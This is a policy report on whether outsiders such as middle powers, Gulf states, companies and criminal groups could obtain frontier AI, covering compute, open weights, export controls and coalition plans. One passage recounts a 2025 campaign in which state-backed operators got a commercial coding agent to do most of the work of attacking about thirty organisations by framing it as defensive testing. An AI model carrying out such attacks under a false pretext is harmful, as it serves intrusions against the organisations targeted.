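# Could small states, companies or private groups acquire frontier AI, and what would change if they did?

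## What counts as frontier AI, and who stands outside it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, draft contracts, work through mathematics and find weaknesses in computer networks, unlike the narrow systems that banks have long used to spot fraud. A few firms in the United States and China build these models, and those firms and their governments set the terms on which everyone else uses them.

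An outsider is any actor other than the United States, China and the firms that lead the frontier. The term covers actors as different as Japan and a ransomware gang, so it needs to be divided into narrower groups to be of much use. Many outsiders are already trying to change their position. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023.

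### What there is to acquire

A model is a long list of numbers called weights. In training, a developer runs enormous quantities of text, code and images through the model, and software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that its predictions improve slightly each time. When training stops, the weights are fixed and form a file that would fit on one hard drive. For the largest models, this file is a few terabytes.

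Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training it. Training a frontier model uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, but a small cluster can run the result. Designers also reduce the computation needed for inference by using only part of the model at a time. M4, a new model from the Chinese company MiniMax, has 2.74 trillion weights but uses only 66 billion of them for each fragment of a word it processes, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026).

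Most leading firms keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access to the models over the internet, but other developers publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models, including by training away their safeguards. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places the model in the three-trillion-weight class.

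Compute means the chips and processing that training and inference both need. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) put the world's stock of AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. It also found that a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so even the United States doesn't control the whole supply chain.

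### Who leads, and where the chips are

By mid-July 2026 six developers had models at the top of the field, all of them American or Chinese. In early June only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model scoring above 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of AI tests. Four more passed that score by mid-July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026): SpaceXAI and Meta from the United States, and Moonshot AI and Z.ai from China. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with a score of 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second.

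Nobody outside those companies legitimately holds the weights of either model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight flagship releases that month from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, all closed. An outsider who matched every model on general sale would still fall short of what the leaders can use themselves, because some capability is restricted. Anthropic supplies Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, mainly to organisations that pass its checks. OpenAI also vets customers for GPT-6 Cyber.

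China is competing to build frontier AI but is behind. MiniMax, which designed its M4 model to run on Chinese chips, concedes that it trails the best foreign models by a wide margin. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer, scores open and closed models on one fixed scale. On 3 December, he had Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, at 337, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

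The most commonly quoted figure is that the United States and China hold 90 per cent of the world's AI compute. It appears in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the index behind the project count above, and comes from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI for May 2025. That estimate put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Epoch AI's newer *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to track the chips themselves, and estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. The two methods measure different things, so the gap between them isn't evidence that compute is spreading. It is safer to say that the two countries hold between 80 and 90 per cent.

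National shares also don't show who controls the machines. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, some of it in other countries. Chinese firms rent compute abroad. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity comes from remote access to foreign data centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. A country like Malaysia can therefore host many AI chips, which bring rent, jobs and electricity costs, without gaining a frontier model.

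### Five kinds of outsider

**Rich small states** have money, cheap energy and governments that can decide quickly, but they lack chips of their own and a large pool of local researchers. The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that the country has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has also trained its own family of open-weight models, Falcon, and its state fund MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its first advanced Nvidia chips arrived in May 2026, after it gave Washington security assurances (The National, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, 2026). But according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), its two main compute companies can buy American chips without a licence only until 6 April 2027, unless they become US companies,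 and the rule doesn't explain what becoming one involves. The country also relies on expatriate talent and is exposed to Iranian attack, according to the Atlantic Council's *The new playbook for AI leadership*. Saudi Arabia is following a similar path through its state company HUMAIN, with more than $100 billion planned.

**Middle powers** are states with real economic or diplomatic weight, other than the United States and China. Unlike the Gulf states, France, Japan and South Korea have engineers, universities and industrial data. Japan and South Korea also control parts of the supply chain that American firms can't do without, such as chip materials and high-bandwidth memory. But all three lack scale. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) compares the roughly €30 billion that the European Union hopes to raise for giant AI data centres with the more than $700 billion that five American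 companies may spend in 2026 alone. France's Mistral relies on Nvidia hardware and Microsoft money. Japan's Noetra project, with 44 corporate and institutional investors, plans to run on some 27,500 Nvidia chips. South Korea does best for its size, with eight models on Epoch AI's list of notable releases in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese models.

These governments tend to call their aim sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can build, run or govern without another state's permission. The term is broad enough to cover projects with foreign partners. CNAS found at least one such partner in more than three-fifths of the sovereign AI projects it tracks, and an American company in four-fifths of those. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies, none of which is building a frontier model alone: specialise in one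 part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, pool sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries.

**States with strong cyber forces but little compute** differ in that their main asset is the ability to break into other people's networks. North Korea is the clearest example. It has experienced state hackers, but sanctions bar it from buying advanced chips, and no large AI cluster there is publicly known. It would find using a frontier model far easier than making one. Israel has comparable or better skills and more resources. Freedom Bunker's *Fueling Next Wave Of Innovation* (2026) quotes Nvidia's plan to deploy more than 200,000 AI chips there by 2030 with several cloud providers, so Israel may not belong in this group for long.

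**Companies and very rich individuals** can hire quickly and take risks that a finance ministry wouldn't. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI shows that a late entrant can reach the frontier, but this took a great deal of compute. Epoch AI ranks the parent company's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI also finds that much of the world's compute lies outside the top laboratories, so there is plenty for others to bid for. But a company lacks a state's legal standing. Some government has jurisdiction over its offices, chips and bank accounts, and can give it orders.

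**Criminal and armed groups** have the fewest resources and perhaps the least need for the best models. They can't openly order ten thousand chips, but they can open an account under a false name or download an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign in 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to target about thirty organisations by presenting the work as defensive testing. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators had state backing, but they used ordinary commercial accounts and largely open-source tools, which groups without state backing can also obtain.

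### Four ways to get hold of it

An outsider can build a model, buy or rent access to one, copy what others have released, or steal one. Each route gives the outsider something quite different.

| Route | What the acquirer ends up holding | Can anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The weights, plus a team that can train the next model | Not the model; but a supplier state can refuse chips for its successor |
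| Buy or rent | An account on someone else's model, or chips to run one's own | An account, at once; installed chips, only with difficulty |
| Copy | An open-weight model, or an imitation trained on a stronger model's answers | Not after the download; the developer can keep the next version closed |
| Steal | The weights as they stood on the day of the theft | Hardly ever, since the thief can duplicate the file |

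Renting is the cheapest route and the least secure. Woodward and Rogoyski's central example is from June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every user. Buying chips is safer, though the seller's government still controls the next shipment. According to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, the US government announced on 16 November that companies will need permission to ship top AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and that data centres anywhere will need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms.

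An outsider can copy a model in two ways. The first is to download an open-weight model, which provides exactly what the developer published, but late. The lag between a capability appearing in a leading closed model and in an open-weight one averaged four months overall, and six to seven months for cyber skills, in the estimates gathered in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The second is distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own on the answers. The developer gets its own weights and some of the stronger model's ability, but it needs access to the stronger model to do this.

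Woodward and Rogoyski value open weights as a hedge because no foreign government can switch them off, and they advise states to keep the files and the machines to run them rather than trust that a download site will stay open. The advice is sound as far as it goes, but a downloaded or stolen model doesn't improve as the frontier advances, and its holder may not know how to make a better one. Only those who build models gain the means to keep up, which is one reason some governments pay to build models that are worse than the free ones.

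In practice, outsiders mix the routes. CNAS reports that most of the national model projects that disclose their starting point adapt foreign open-weight models, most of them American. About 40 per cent of all the projects now start from scratch, and all of these lag far behind the frontier. Roughly two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion in Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### Leading, matching and having enough

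People who disagree about what outsiders can do are often talking about different goals. Leading the frontier means having the best model in the world, a position that even the richest firms hold for only weeks at a time. Fable 5.2, for example, displaced a Google model that had only recently taken the top spot. Matching the frontier means staying close behind the leader over successive releases. Moonshot got that close in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came within three points of the leader, but doing so repeatedly is much harder.

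Some tasks don't need a frontier model, and a model good enough for one of them is far easier to acquire. Switzerland trained a model called Apertus, which is not close to the frontier. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and according to CNAS, it does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

Other jobs involve an opponent, and how capable a model must be depends on that opponent. Woodward and Rogoyski grant that much of cyber defence, such as sorting through logs or reviewing code, doesn't need a frontier model, but they call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity", because attackers may be using something better. How capable an attacker's model must be depends on how well the victim is defended. The AI-assisted campaigns they reviewed relied on unpatched systems and default passwords, which a model well short of the frontier can find.

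Therefore, "no outsider will catch the leaders" and "dangerous capability will soon be everywhere" can both be true. In much of the debate about outsiders, people defend one of these claims against the other.

### Where opinion divides

Four views about who will have frontier AI have serious defenders. The first is that a few actors will hold the frontier and everyone else will have to bargain with them. The second is that a determined outsider can build its own frontier AI. The third is that the race for first place is a distraction, because capabilities spread within months and society must adapt to them. The fourth is that capabilities could spread this way, but that governments must prevent it because the danger would be too great.

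Six questions separate them, and evidence bears on each:

- Can money buy a place at the frontier?
- How far behind are the models anyone can copy?
- Could a capable attacker steal a frontier model?
- Can access be bought, and can the seller take it back?
- What could a small state or a private group do with the capability?
- Are many holders more dangerous than few, and can rules cover them?

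## The view that a few will hold the frontier and everyone else must bargain

Holders of this view expect the United States and China to keep the frontier between them, and they advise other governments to bargain for access rather than build rival systems. In *The Race Worth Winning*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Leicht and Ball (2026) tell middle powers that frontier development is "a race they were never going to win" and urge them to compete at adapting imported AI to their governments and economies. Anton Leicht studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and Dean Ball has advised the White House on AI. Woodward and Rogoyski, both of the University of Surrey, give similar advice on national security grounds. They find that no state besides the two leaders is on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

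### Why outsiders end up dependent

The argument begins with the rising cost of staying at the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski rely on estimates by Epoch AI that the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a state that spent $200 million on one training run would need about $2.5 billion to keep the same relative position two years later. Older capability gets cheaper, because better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. A determined state can therefore always build a model as capable as last year's, but its adversaries may be using a more capable one.

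Money also doesn't buy everything a leading laboratory has. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of development costs, and much of their skill comes from earlier training runs that an outsider never did. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that a state starting from nothing could hire such a workforce. This argument is weaker than the one about cost, since researchers can change employers and countries. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite Stanford's finding that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, so some of them may be available elsewhere.

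The gap could also widen by itself. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a scenario study posted on the forum LessWrong, considers what happens once AI does most AI research. If the best AI then produces the fastest improvements in AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. That hasn't clearly happened yet, since Kimi K3 came close to the leader in July.

A government might respond by relying on AI less. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by the Oxford Martin School, describes a choice between dependency and weakness. States that adopt American or Chinese systems expose themselves to data theft, service restrictions and poor terms of trade, while those that hold back risk falling behind in productivity, science and military power. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, considers falling behind the worse risk. He expects attackers to have near-leading AI whatever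 a government decides, by stealing models, using open ones, or bypassing the safeguards on commercial ones. A country that defends itself with weaker AI than its attackers have accepts what he calls a security deficit.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of dependence in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can cut an adversary off from the network or watch the traffic passing through it. Farrell and Newman call these the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect. One of their examples was SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to send payment orders. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European and American pressure, and the US Treasury has used its records since 2001 to trace terrorist financing.

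Woodward and Rogoyski apply this theory to AI, where the hub is a few models and the data centres that run them. A question that a ministry in Lisbon puts to a closed American model goes to servers run by the developer or a cloud company. The developer can stop the service at any time, and the US government can order it to, as it did in June 2026.

A government can also restore access selectively, which is useful in diplomacy. Woodward and Rogoyski expect dependent states to face conditions such as limits on technology cooperation with China. China has similar power, since it could stop its companies from releasing the weights of future models.

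The panopticon effect requires no special equipment, because customers themselves send their material to the provider's servers. A ministry that asks a foreign model to check its software or summarise its negotiating papers has sent that material abroad. This visibility can also help protect against misuse, as when Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service.

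Other technology companies have already used chokepoints in wartime. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes Ukrainian sea drones that lost their connection in 2022 on the way to Russian warships, because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service in the area. Ukraine was running the operation with its own armed forces but couldn't compel Musk to connect the drones. During this year's war with Iran, the imaging company Planet Labs withheld satellite pictures of the region at the White House's request.

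Repeated coercion encourages customers to leave. Woodward and Rogoyski see a warning for governments that control frontier AI in the history of GPS, the American satellite navigation system, whose civilian signal the United States deliberately degraded until 2000. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, and Europe did so despite decades of alliance with Washington. But leaving is harder with AI, because a frontier model falls behind within months, while a navigation system stays useful for many years once built.

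### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much an outsider has to bargain for depends on how AI develops. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) build four scenarios from two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the frontier premium, which is the gap in capability between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. A hospital that wants summaries of patients' notes may lose little by using a free model, but a navy defending its network against the best available AI may lose a great deal.

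**Chokepoint World** combines fast progress with a large premium. One company or a small group develops systems that others can't easily copy. Large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, the leading laboratories learn to block distillation, and American export controls preserve the lead in chips. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict its best models. Its allies may win access for some government agencies, but the public gets very little.

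Judging by their names, the other three scenarios seem to fit the remaining combinations. **Tiered Access** fits slow progress with a large premium, where the best models are still worth withholding but governments have time to negotiate over who gets which ones. **Transform or Die** fits fast progress with a small premium, where almost anyone can obtain a strong model and the danger is reorganising the economy around it too slowly. **Adopt for Advantage** fits slow progress with a small premium, where AI behaves more like an ordinary technology and the countries that use it well gain most.

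The case for bargaining is therefore strongest when the premium is large. When the premium is small, a government can download most of what it needs, and its main task is putting AI to use, as Leicht and Ball emphasise. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy group founded by the former British prime minister, expects most of AI's economic and strategic value to come from such use in any case.

Winter-Levy and his co-authors acknowledge that their variables aren't independent, since heavy spending on compute could both speed progress and extend the leader's advantage. Faster progress also widens the gap in capability even when the lag doesn't change. If open models stay four months behind, the gap is whatever the leaders gain in four months. Nobody knows how fast progress will be. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, that many leaders of frontier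 laboratories think superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every field, could arrive within three to five years, while other researchers are more sceptical.

### What outsiders can offer

Governments have to act before they know which future they will face, so Winter-Levy and his co-authors favour leverage over the AI supply chain. They consider it valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in those that most threaten middle powers. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures those chips.

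Most countries have nothing comparable. Chatham House advises them to find one or two niches where they are already strong, concentrate investment there, and trade what they make for guaranteed long-term access to models. It also wants governments to be able to block foreign takeovers, and cites Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, a London laboratory, for more than $500 million as a cautionary example. This advice is hard to follow because nobody can yet say which companies will be as important in the 2030s as ASML is now.

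A country without a niche may still have land and electricity. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that middle powers build secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access. The companies would get more computing capacity and a stronger position in disputes with their own government. Forethought wants the hosts to insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get and comparable access for their armed forces. It also suggests that the hosts buy large stakes in the AI companies and support American foreign policy, so that the American government has a reason to keep them strong.

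Forethought also recommends heavy use of AI, because losing a large foreign market is expensive for a company. But the more of its economy a country runs on a foreign model, the more the country loses too if the service stops.

In Forethought's optimistic case, access to frontier AI might be enough on its own to keep middle powers economically important. AI creates value when firms combine it with factories, skilled workers and supplier relationships, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain would go to their customers. But Forethought doesn't treat this case as the default. Without a successful bargain, it expects the United States to become economically dominant, and it gives a 99 per cent share of world output as an illustration.

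A state bargains better if it can manage when the other side refuses. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore divide sovereignty into parts that a small state can buy separately, and give a rough cost for each.

| Form of sovereignty | What the state gets | Rough cost | Risk it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Its own machines, running open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier cuts off access |
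| Data and governance | Control over national data, and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreigners see sensitive data |
| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and priorities | Under $10 million per model | The market neglects local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and people able to run and adapt AI | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state can't judge or use what it buys |

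All these measures together cost far less than trying to build a frontier model, though they don't produce one. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, keeping an open-weight model in reserve, and regularly practising the switch to it.

The hardware for a basic fallback is affordable. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, and at that rate 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million. Serving a whole government would take many times more chips. Chatham House considers foreign open models a much better fallback than foreign closed ones, but still a form of dependence.

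### Whether leverage would hold

Bargaining depends on the stronger side caring what it would lose from a refusal, and critics can point out that Washington may accept the loss. American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, yet the June 2026 order overrode their commercial interests. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* (2026) adds that even Britain's special relationship with the United States began to erode when Washington used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions. Military competition would make bargaining harder still. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a great power that expects AI to give it a decisive military advantage will guard its best systems closely, including from third countries.

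Forethought replies that the United States needs its allies to beat China. It argues that if Washington refuses allies access and Beijing offers it, they should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments now discuss. It would also reverse existing policy, because the Dutch government, at American urging, has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. The Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* (2026) proposes a milder version, in which India, France and Japan form a bloc too large to bully and threaten to switch to open-weight models.

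Both threats are weakest when middle powers would need them most. The threat to switch to open models is credible when those models are nearly as good as closed ones, but then losing access to the frontier does little harm. In Chokepoint World, the open models are poor substitutes and China is falling further behind. Control over chips and machinery would still give middle powers leverage there, which supports Carnegie's preference for it, but it works slowly. An order to stop serving a model takes effect within days, while American data centres would keep running for years on the chips they already have after an ally stopped supplying new ones.

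Forethought tries to close that gap with two further proposals. The first is a deal that trades chips for access to frontier AI, enforced by the ability to disable American data centres if Washington breaks it. The second is to demand that any superintelligence refuse to help the United States crush other countries. Forethought doubts that Washington would agree to the second, which might mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI. Other countries would also struggle to verify that nobody could later retrain or replace the system.

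Forethought expects middle powers to lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, so they should seek guarantees while it still needs their factories and machines. States with little to offer can't rely on such bargaining, so Woodward and Rogoyski's cheaper measures matter more for them. With a tested local fallback, their ministries and power grids would still have AI after a cut-off, though it would be weaker.

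## The view that a determined outsider can build its own

Some people think a weaker fallback would fail a country when the country needed it most. If the best AI comes to determine who wins in war and in markets, they argue, any country without it will be at the mercy of those that have it, so it should build its own frontier system whatever the cost. Leicht's *The Moonshot* (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument, although he usually advises governments to bargain. He wrote it in June, days after the American order that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models. In his account, Washington acted for domestic reasons and didn't seriously consider its allies, which lost the models as a side effect.

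Leicht offers the essay either as a plan for governments that find the will to carry it out or as a reductio ad absurdum, with requirements so extreme that they show the idea can't work. He leans towards the second reading, and told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that the project probably won't happen. For now he prefers deals in which allies host data centres for American laboratories in return for guaranteed access to their models. He would change his mind if Washington blocked such deals and governments became willing to pay for the project.

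### What has to be true

Leicht's conclusion follows only if the frontier is decisive, American supply is unreliable, and fast followers (developers that stay a few months behind the leaders) aren't good enough. A government that doubts any of these premises has a cheaper option.

The argument that frontier AI is decisive depends on small leads growing into large ones. Suppose American companies discover a useful new material three months before European ones. Today that may hardly matter, because a product using it could take two years to leave the production line anyway. But if AI also speeds up testing and manufacturing, Leicht argues, the leader can patent the material, sell the product first and use the results to improve the next one. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* compares middle powers without frontier AI to Japan when American steam warships arrived and its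 own fleet couldn't fight them.

Critics doubt that most work is like this. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that models near the frontier are good enough for the great majority of uses, including manufacturing, healthcare and shipping, except for some military ones. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), the economist Cristina Caffarra ridicules the idea that frontier models are the core of all value. If the critics are right, a country loses little by running open models and has no reason to spend hundreds of billions on a better one. Experience so far supports them for most civilian work, but Leicht's premise is about systems that don't exist yet.

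The June order is the main evidence that American supply is unreliable, but interpretations of it differ. In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, a post he wrote with a colleague, Grimm suggests that Washington wanted to block the model for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were the easiest tool. He expects narrower restrictions as American rules mature. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* also finds this plausible but calls the government's reasoning opaque. Leicht himself called the episode a red herring in his interview, since American firms lost the model too and so gained no advantage over foreign ones.

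That is some comfort to a European company worried about American competitors, but not to a European ministry that relied on the model, because the ministry lost access regardless of what Washington intended. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, report that the European Commission now acknowledges that frontier capabilities come mostly from outside the EU and that opaque processes often determine who gets them. If American supply proved reliable, buying access would be far cheaper than building a frontier model.

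Leicht objects that a developer can be a fast follower in only two ways. It can do all its own research more slowly than the leaders, but then it spends almost as much as they do and never has the best product to sell. Or it can learn from the leaders' models, including by distillation, but this works only while the leaders let others use those models. He also doubts that the US government would tolerate a follower that published its models, because every dangerous new capability would reach America's enemies within months. American companies would also have only those months to sell each new capability before a free version appeared.

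Lawfare describes a cheaper option, called AI latency, for a coalition that only needs to follow the frontier. The coalition would maintain the skills to distil and adapt the best open-weight models, drawing on national bodies such as France's Mistral or Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. This would protect its members against a sudden loss of access. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a lead of a few months is decisive, because it accepts being months behind the frontier.

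### Who would join, and who might leave

No middle power could do this alone. Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, and he thinks governments would have to provide most of it because private capital markets outside the United States are too shallow. He also expects American retaliation that only a bloc could withstand. Europe would bring its industry and tax base, but it lacks a frontier laboratory and the compute to train a frontier model. Canada and Britain have researchers, Japan and South Korea have strong positions in the chip supply chain, and Australia, Canada and Norway could host data centres.

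Leicht would start the coalition with the EU, Canada and Australia, and leave it open to Britain, Japan and South Korea. Those three could contribute a great deal, but they depend on American security guarantees and still hope that their own ties to Washington will get them access. The United States could also split the coalition after it formed, for example by offering Britain large data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, or by threatening other members with tariffs and an end to intelligence sharing.

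Leicht's remedy is to make members hand over most of the money, staff and infrastructure access at the start, with no refunds. The money would fund a private company organised like an existing frontier laboratory, and each government would deal with it through one representative who understands the technology. This would stop a finance minister from pulling out to save money, but Washington could still make membership painful, because a government that has already paid still has exporters and armed forces to protect. The first payment might also be too small. Leicht expects a six-month delay to add at least $100 billion to the cost, and any second round of contributions would give members another chance to leave.

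Money wouldn't guarantee supplies either. By Leicht's rough guess, the project would need three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. At first it would probably also need American coding agents, the AI systems that now write much of the software at leading laboratories. Washington could withhold both. Leicht proposes that the participating governments respond by threatening to limit exports of Dutch chipmaking machines and, if South Korea joined, Korean memory chips. He also thinks American officials might expect the project to fail, as earlier European efforts did, and allow the chip sales before the project looked dangerous. But those officials would find it hard to dismiss a project to which governments had committed $500 billion on the first day.

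In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes using the same leverage for a smaller goal. Middle powers would pool their control over chip machinery, memory, energy and industrial data to demand access to American models instead of building their own. He admits that ASML, the strongest of these assets, has won Europe almost no leverage so far, because the United States can retaliate over security, finance and trade. A joint threat might work better. His coalition could break up for the same reasons as Leicht's, but its members would learn whether it holds before spending $500 billion. If it did hold, they could later use it to build a model.

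*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, whose authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is more optimistic about building. It accepts, as Brookings does, that no group of middle powers could match American spending, but argues that a partnership could still reach the frontier by concentrating on a few promising research directions and on reliable AI for industries that need to trust their tools. The *Blueprint* also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available to the partnership, because it includes people who left for American laboratories and would have to be willing to return.

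The *Blueprint* and Leicht disagree about the value of a project that falls short of the frontier. The *Blueprint* expects even an unsuccessful partnership to leave its members with trained researchers, good datasets and useful data centres, although it accepts that only frontier capability would remove their dependence. Leicht calls anything less than a serious attempt at the frontier "sovereignty theatre".

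The European Council on Foreign Relations proposes a club that would require much less of its members. The EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea would together research alternatives to current AI methods, such as AI that controls robots. The EU would let other members use its planned giant data centres (gigafactories) in return for a fee and access to those members' own facilities. The club would be easy to join, and the American government would have little reason to break it up.

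It would also be small. The EU opened a call for seven gigafactories in July, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). If each held 100,000 chips, the seven together would have less than a quarter of the three million that Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. The club therefore depends on finding a method that needs fewer chips than the leaders' method. Nobody can rule that out, but the leaders have kept improving quickly with existing methods since the Council made its proposal early this year.

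### Gulf money as a third pole

Bilal Baloch, writing for the Atlantic Council (2026), argues that the Gulf states can use their wealth to get around American and Chinese control over AI. He is a partner in an Abu Dhabi venture capital fund, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He says that control comes from legal authority over the companies that own the models, and that Gulf sovereign wealth funds answer to neither government. The funds invested more than $23 billion in AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, including $12.9 billion from Abu Dhabi's Mubadala.

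Baloch also sees an Arabic-language market that the leaders neglect. Arabic has more than 400 million native speakers but makes up about 0.6 per cent of the training data of leading models. Abu Dhabi has trained a version of its Falcon model on original Arabic text. He compares the Gulf states, which deal with both American AI companies and Chinese hardware suppliers, to the Non-Aligned Movement of countries that refused to take sides in the Cold War.

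The argument's weakness, which Baloch acknowledges, is that the money still has to buy chips and frontier models from the same two jurisdictions. He also thinks the region's main constraint is its shortage of skilled people. Leicht notes that the United Arab Emirates had trouble persuading Washington to let it import chips at all, so it was in no position to demand guaranteed access to models too. Capital available without anyone's permission mainly helps a project that has researchers and chips but lacks investors.

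In June the EU chose a consortium called EUROPA to build an open model and gave it up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's public supercomputing capacity for a year, according to AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* (2026). The Italian company that leads the consortium, Domyn, is backed partly by Abu Dhabi's G42, according to Money.bg's *Ferrari на изкуствения интелект*. Gulf investors could pay for more such work, but relying on them would also give the US government another way to apply pressure, because the Emirates want American chips for themselves.

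### Galileo, Airbus and CERN

People who favour pooling often point to earlier European successes. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, had the most similar motive. Hein recalls in *Inside Galileo* that by the mid-1990s pilots, ship captains and farmers around the world relied on GPS, which was free to use. Europe still paid for its own system, which is good evidence that governments will spend heavily to avoid depending on an ally.

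Galileo was also very late. GPS became fully operational in 1995, and Galileo began its first services 21 years later, in December 2016. The delay did little harm, because the job of a navigation system hadn't changed. Many phones now combine the two systems, according to Techsvet.cz's *Evropa dává sbohem americkému GPS*. A coalition that took 21 years to match today's frontier AI models would do so in 2047.

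Airbus is a better commercial comparison. The Hindustan Times presents it as proof that countries too small to compete with American aircraft makers alone could do so together. In Social Europe, the economist Diane Coyle calls for an "Airbus for AI" that governments would fund and commercial managers would run. Airbus's first airliner used American-designed engines, so a project can survive dependence on an American supplier if the supplier is willing to sell and its government doesn't object. But a successful airliner sells for decades, which gives a late entrant time to recover its costs, whereas a frontier model may lead for only a few weeks.

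Other European ventures tried to copy Airbus with less success. *Airbus of… Lessons for European Industrial Collaboration* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, compares Airbus with Galileo and projects in computing and cloud services. It finds that cooperation works best when partners have few attractive alternatives, bring different strengths and expect a fair return, and when governments can create demand for the product.

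An AI coalition would benefit from its members' different strengths, since Dutch machines, Korean memory and Canadian electricity don't compete with each other. But its members would also have alternatives to working together, which would weaken it. Britain, Japan and South Korea can each seek their own deal with Washington. Unidata, a French, German and Dutch computer venture in CERRE's comparison, collapsed in 1975 after France chose to merge its computer maker with a company under American control.

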